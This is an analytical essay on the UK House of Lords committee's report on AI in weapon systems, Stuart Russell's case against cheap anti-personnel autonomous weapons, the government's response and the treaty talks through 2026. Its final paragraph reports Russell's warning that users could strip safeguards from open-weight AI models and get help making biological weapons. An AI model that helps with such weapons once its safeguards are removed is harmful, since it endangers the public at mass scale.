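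In paragraph 237 the committee named the same two obstacles, "pay and ethical concerns". It found that the ministry offered around half of what commercial employers paid because its staff had to be on civil service grades. The committee recommended new pay scales or secondments from private companies. The point about ethical concerns may have come from Russell, but the conclusion does not show that it did.

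The remedies deal only with pay, and a higher salary will not persuade a researcher who thinks the work is wrong. This matters less because the committee also wanted staff who could scrutinise private manufacturers' offers, and someone who refuses to write targeting software may be willing to look for faults in it.

### Where the committee stopped short

In paragraph 204 the committee called for the "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It said that systems that could not comply with international humanitarian law "should be prohibited" and that Britain should lead the effort. According to its summary, the outcome could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarify existing law, and the committee treated the form as less important than getting an effective agreement soon. Drone Wars UK therefore overstated the committee's position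 when it described it as unequivocal support for a treaty.

Russell wanted states to ban a whole class of weapon, whether or not a particular model could be used lawfully. For example, a small drone might recognise enemy soldiers more reliably than a frightened infantryman does. Suppose an officer sends it against a machine-gun crew in an empty field. The targets are combatants, the army needs the field, and there are no civilians nearby, so the attack is lawful. A drone that can do this reliably could pass the committee's test, even though it belongs to the class Russell wanted banned.

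Suppose that a factory makes a million of these drones, and that a militia buys ten thousand and sets them to kill every adult man in a town. The massacre is a war crime, but it does not make the drone an unlawful weapon, because other people can still use it lawfully. Better accuracy would only make the drone better at finding the men. A test of legal compliance assesses what a weapon can do when used by a force that means to obey the law, while a ban by class also takes account of what will happen once many other people own it.

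The 1997 landmine treaty is a precedent for such a ban. An army can lay anti-personnel mines in a fenced and marked field without breaking the general law of war, but states that join the treaty give up that use along with all others. If the imaginary drone is more careful than the infantryman, more civilians may die in some battles because it is banned. Russell thought the promised precision "remains to be seen", and pointed out that piloted drones had harmed many more civilians than people had first understood. That is a reason to doubt the benefit, but it does not rule it out.

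The committee's proposal would still add to existing law, because states disagree about which autonomous weapons IHL already prohibits and the committee wanted them to agree on criteria. The committee also said that keeping "human moral agency" was central to compliance. A strict version of this could achieve much of what Russell wanted. If a person had to approve every target, the number of available operators would again limit the size of an attack.

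The committee did not go that far. In paragraph 103 it asked only the British government to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly when selecting and attacking targets. It set no minimum level of control, and had conceded in the previous paragraph that "context-appropriate" control is hard to define because the right amount depends on the complexity of the system, the training of the operator, and where and for how long the weapon is in use.

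The committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon would have suited Russell, who wanted a broad definition that negotiators could narrow. Adding "designed to attack people" to it would describe roughly the weapons he wanted banned.

### The missing argument

Russell had told the committee that mass destruction was the core of the case against these weapons. He said people understand why "we do not sell nuclear weapons in Tesco's", and he wanted them to see cheap autonomous weapons in the same way. Lord Lisvane took this as encouragement for the committee to help the public debate, and the committee later recommended that the government engage the public on the subject. Russell's evidence had little to do with that recommendation, since Lord Lisvane had added that public engagement was already one of the committee's purposes.

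Russell's argument about mass destruction does not appear in the committee's conclusions on risk. The six that the ministry groups together in its reply cover enemy weapons, armed groups, escalation, nuclear command and the government's recent declaration on AI safety. Russell had complained to the peers about a similar omission by the US Congressional Research Service, whose guide to autonomous weapons listed the pros and cons but left out "the main con argument" until 2022.

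The committee also weighed evidence in favour of autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK quotes passages from the body of the report in which witnesses claimed that these weapons could be faster, more accurate and more resilient than existing ones, could reduce casualties, and could protect "our people from harm". The fallacy Russell described was meant to answer the last claim. The committee concluded that "determining the net effect" of the weapons was difficult. It was more positive in paragraph 149, where it said that military AI, including autonomous weapons, could bring Britain and its allies "significant strategic benefits" such as stronger conventional deterrence. Russell had expected cheap anti-personnel weapons to do the opposite, by shifting power from major states to rogue states and armed groups.

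Members also had to choose between experts who disagreed about the technology. Lord Houghton later called the technical evidence "extremely diverse" in its views on risk and timescale. Lord Fairfax told Russell that an earlier witness had dismissed AI as overhyped and "just applied statistics", and had said it was advancing in a straight line. Russell agreed there was some hype, but said that within about a decade machines had gone from failing at tasks such as recognising speech and walking on legs to succeeding at them.

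Drone Wars UK, which campaigns for controls on autonomous weapons and had submitted evidence, had a simpler explanation for the committee's caution: a panel drawn from the political and military establishment was "never remotely likely" to oppose the development of new weapons. The membership makes this plausible, but the committee was willing to rule out a whole use of AI when the danger seemed great enough. It asked the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, though it made no similar request about small drones that hunt people.

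## How did the government respond, and has British policy moved since?

In February 2024 ministers refused to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, and in April they rejected the committee's call for a swift international agreement. They did not mention Russell or answer his argument about mass destruction. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government that July, but British policy has changed very little. Britain still prefers to discuss these weapons in Geneva, where Russia blocked an attempt to start treaty negotiations in November 2026.

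### Why ministers refused a definition

Before the committee reported, the UK Ministry of Defence had mainly warned that a definition could go out of date. In its February reply, the ministry gave a more revealing reason, that participants in the debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban on some of the weapons. Ministers called this a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", with Russia at war in Ukraine.

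Russell had complained that the old British definition made a ban impossible to negotiate, as if this were a mistake officials would want to correct. The government's reply suggests that officials saw an advantage in it. Russell had also asked why Britain opposed a treaty on weapons it had apparently renounced. According to the reply, ministers wanted "freedom of action" to develop defensive systems.

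The government had some grounds for concern. It argued that hostile states would use international pressure and legal instruments to hold back research in responsible countries while pursuing dangerous uses themselves. If Britain signed a treaty, Parliament, the courts and campaigners would watch whether the government complied, while the Russian government would face much less scrutiny. But this is an argument against a treaty that only one side obeys, not against adopting a definition. The United States has had an official definition for years and was still resisting binding rules in 2026.

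Ministers also objected that the committee's definitions describe what a weapon could do, regardless of the controls its users place on it. A ban based on them might cover systems that never act autonomously in practice, because of their "underlying system potential". For example, the ministry would want to keep a drone whose software can choose targets but whose crew has switched that feature off. Russell's proposed air gap would rule it out, because a change of software could make the drone autonomous again. That potential matters less to a commander who intends to leave the feature off than to an inspector, who cannot check that it stays off after the inspection.

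### Human involvement without a limit on numbers

Ministers relied on "context-appropriate human involvement" instead of a definition, and they explained the phrase better than before. They said a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than fighting in a crowded city. People could control a weapon by testing it, training its operators, setting its limits before an attack, monitoring it and investigating afterwards.

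Ministers did not say that a person must approve each target. This makes sense for a ship under missile attack, whose crew may not have time to approve every shot. But an officer who had tested ten thousand drones, set their boundaries and watched them on a screen might also meet the British standard, so the standard does not limit the size of an attack as the need for pilots did.

### Does existing law deal with the problem?

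Ministers called international humanitarian law (IHL) an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" and said the expert group in Geneva was the best place to discuss autonomous weapons. They were open to some new international texts, and in March 2023 Britain had co-sponsored draft articles meant to prevent autonomous weapons that by their nature could not be used lawfully. That May it joined 51 other states in stating that IHL already prohibits some weapons. It later agreed to a new mandate for the expert group to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

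The ministers' case is sound but incomplete. IHL covers attacks with autonomous weapons as much as attacks with rifles, and a new treaty might add little for an army that already takes the law seriously. But Russell's argument was about how many of these weapons there are and who owns them. IHL mainly governs how people fight, and it does not limit how many lawful weapons a factory may make.

The legal reviews that ministers described have the same limitation. A reviewer asks whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The answer for a small drone would probably be the same whether the army bought ten or a million. British reviewers also have no authority over a foreign factory that sells to a militia. A defender of the government could reply that export controls, which ministers mentioned, are meant to limit supply.

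### Enemies and armed groups

The committee had warned of a "sole-ownership fallacy", a phrase ministers neither disputed nor repeated. They said "significant work" was under way to understand enemy threats, protect British systems and develop countermeasures, but gave no examples of its results.

The government was more specific about armed groups. It said Britain would, where appropriate, use existing export controls and non-proliferation agreements to limit the spread of sensitive technologies and discourage states from passing them on. The Home Office's Counter-Drones Unit was also helping police forces detect, track and identify drones.

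This part of the reply comes closest to Russell's concern, because it deals with who gets the weapons. Britain can use export controls to stop its own manufacturers from selling to dangerous buyers, and it can press its allies to do the same. But export controls do little about a factory in a country that wants the business, and they are awkward to apply to parts that hobbyists buy. Ministers also described what the police would do when "someone decides to use a drone", but Russell had been talking about tens of thousands of drones.

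In its reply, the government thanks the witnesses without naming any of them and never mentions mass destruction. But ministers were answering the committee's conclusions, which left out the argument about mass destruction, so its absence from the reply does not show that anyone in the ministry considered it and found it wrong.

The government was a little more receptive to Russell's more technical evidence. Ministers accepted that a weapon may need retraining and retesting when the setting in which it is used changes, a practical version of his point that the same bridge can be a lawful target one week and not the next. They also accepted that weapons which keep learning may need further legal reviews, but set no threshold for one. On recruitment, they admitted that they might not be able to match private pay. They offered AI specialists a "sense of purpose in contributing to national priorities",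 which is unlikely to win over researchers who object to defence work.

### The debate of April 2024

The House of Lords debated the report and the reply on 19 April 2024. According to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament, Lord Lisvane gave the government "two cheers". He welcomed its commitment to human accountability but regretted its refusal to adopt a definition or commit to an international instrument.

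Two members of the committee cited Russell by name. One of them, Lord Browne, cited him when asking for a definition of autonomous weapons. He also repeated a warning from another witness, Professor Taddeo, that unscrupulous states could develop such weapons without calling them autonomous. A government with no definition of its own would find it hard to accuse those states of doing so.

In the House, Lord Clement-Jones referred to Russell's 2021 Reith lecture and did not quote his evidence to the committee. He said the lecture had described "scalable autonomous weapons capable of destruction on a mass scale", an argument missing from the committee's conclusions. Lord Clement-Jones asked how new international law would threaten British defence interests, and whether ministers would support the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding agreement by 2026.

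Other peers were more worried about falling behind. Lord Hamilton said he would be surprised if the Navy was not using its Phalanx guns autonomously against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, and warned against trying to stop all lethal robots. This is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but Russell's proposal covered only weapons designed to attack people.

Lord Houghton complained that some expert witnesses were "technical doom-mongers", while others seemed to earn their living by turning a practical problem into an ethical one. He named no one and may have had Russell in mind, but the technical risk he singled out was of killer robots acquiring "self-generated autonomy". Russell's argument doesn't depend on that risk, since people would decide to launch the weapons he describes. Lord Houghton also said that the committee had come to see how well the law already regulates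 lethal force, "at least by the armed forces of more civilised societies", but Russell was worried about those outside that group.

Earl Attlee, who had not served on the committee, described a drone attacking an enemy unit that any competent officer would see had given up, with its vehicles parked in the open and its soldiers sitting round campfires. He then pointed out that both sides in Ukraine would be jamming each other's drones. In a war of survival, he argued, a country that had a drone able to find and attack targets by itself would have to use it, "absent any relevant treaty", and he thought such a treaty would be hard to negotiate. His point was that an army may have strong reasons to use a weapon even when it knows the weapon will make mistakes like attacking that unit.

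The Earl of Erroll feared that other countries would use humanitarian law to "shackle" Britain and then ignore it themselves. Yet he strongly supported the treaty banning cluster munitions, which Britain has joined and one of its allies has not. If a treaty were worthless whenever major military powers stayed out, Britain should not have joined that one either. The comparison is imperfect because Britain could give up cluster bombs without losing too much, whereas small drones have become central to the fighting in Ukraine.

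The Earl of Minto, replying for the government, was blunter than its written response. He said the kind of international instrument the committee wanted "would be a gift to our adversaries", who could use a definition to constrain responsible countries. He said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that the real safeguard was human involvement. He did not mention Russell or mass destruction. He ran out of time to answer Lord Clement-Jones's questions and promised to write to him about them.

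### Labour in office

Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour in the debate, said that the lack of an agreed definition must make it harder to talk to partners and to industry, and asked whether ministers would at least consider an agreed framework. She also called it "increasingly likely" that some weapons would be fully autonomous, and wanted Britain to use AI and autonomous weapons in line with its values. Labour took office three months later and does not appear to have adopted a definition since.

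The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, sounded more ambitious about rules. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that countries were deploying AI for military use "without agreed rules", and that Britain would lead again. When asked the following month whether the government supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, a defence minister replied that Britain was working "constructively and proactively" on the mandate in Geneva. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* finds a stark gap between the two statements. The minister's answer was close to the position of the Conservatives, who had agreed to the same mandate and promised to play a leading role in fulfilling it.

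In May 2025 Britain helped to lead a joint statement at UN talks in New York that described the Geneva process as the international community's "best chance" of an outcome. Article 36 interprets this as an attempt to stop states from discussing the subject anywhere else. The group campaigns for a treaty, so its account of British motives is hostile, but what happened next partly supports it. In September 2025, 42 states told the Geneva meeting that the draft elements were ready for formal negotiation, and Britain did not join them.

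Sixteen of the 42 were NATO members, including France, Germany and Finland. Their willingness to begin negotiations weakens the claim that the war in Ukraine made talks too dangerous, especially as Finland has a long border with Russia. But Poland and the Baltic states, which are just as exposed, shared Britain's caution and did not sign.

The draft rules aimed to preserve "appropriate human judgement and control" but, as Article 36 complained, did not prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, so the 42 states were not asking for the treaty Russell wanted. Even if negotiators had adopted the draft unchanged, manufacturers could have kept making small drones designed to hunt people, as long as users met the conditions on control.

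Meanwhile, the government was planning for more autonomy. In June 2025, a Labour MP asked whether the regulations on autonomous weapons were adequate. Luke Pollard, the armed forces minister, began his answer with the Strategic Defence Review, the government's plan for the armed forces. He said Britain would use "dynamic networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems" (Hansard's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025)). This does not commit Britain to weapons that choose their own targets, since an autonomous system may carry sensors or supplies, but without a definition it is hard to tell what the plan excludes.

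According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, policymakers have been paying more attention since 2023 to military AI in general, not only to autonomous weapons. Broad statements about AI are easier to agree on. In November 2026 Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, called for humans always to keep control of AI. Even if applied to weapons, that principle would not require Britain to change its policy, because ministers already maintain that British weapons are under meaningful human control.

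### New York and Geneva

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so it offers a way round the Geneva group, where one state can block any decision. Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that Britain had supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in November 2023. The November 2025 resolution passed in committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Austria proposed it with 30 other states, not including Britain.

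The resolution expresses concern about an arms race and about the weapons spreading to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", so a large majority of states has endorsed part of Russell's worry. It asks the states in the Geneva process to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", but does not start negotiations itself.

They agreed a text in early September 2026, which the Dutch foreign minister announced on behalf of 128 countries. A campaigner accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it (The Express Tribune, 2026). The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met for a review conference that November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or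 limit killing by machines without human control.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of drafting. A clear majority had earlier backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a weaker proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold, whose employer, Lex International, advocates a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the failure to Russia.

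States now have until 2028 to work out rules, which NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains could be binding or optional. Any agreement needs consensus, so by preferring this forum Britain is in practice accepting a treaty only if Russia does too.

The outcome is also hard to reconcile with the Earl of Minto's warning that a treaty would be a gift to Britain's adversaries, since Russia, the most dangerous of them, held out until half past three in the morning to refuse one. Ministers could reasonably answer that Russia wants a free hand, and that a state so unwilling even to negotiate would be unlikely to keep its word, but that is not the argument Minto gave the Lords. It would also leave supporters of a treaty free to make one elsewhere without Russia, as states did with landmines. Britain has shown no interest in leading such an effort.

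### Russell's argument since 2023

In a Lords debate on AI and society on 5 June 2026, the Conservative peer Baroness Helic said that autonomous weapons might matter as much as the arrival of nuclear arms but, unlike nuclear arms, were cheap, scalable and hard to contain. She pressed the government on what it was doing to build international controls (UK Defence Journal's *Autonomous weapons an Oppenheimer moment peer warns* (2026)). Russell had told the committee something very similar three years earlier, but by 2026 many campaigners were making the same comparison, and she may have taken it from any of them.

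Russell has continued to warn about drones and other cheap means of mass killing. In November 2026 he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that AI models anyone can download might, within a year, pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. His concern was that users could remove a model's safeguards and get its help to make biological weapons, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He thought the software would be impossible to contain after its release, as he had told the peers about the software for autonomous weapons. He again proposed a hardware remedy, this time suggesting that manufacturers build into their chips a security lock that users could not remove.
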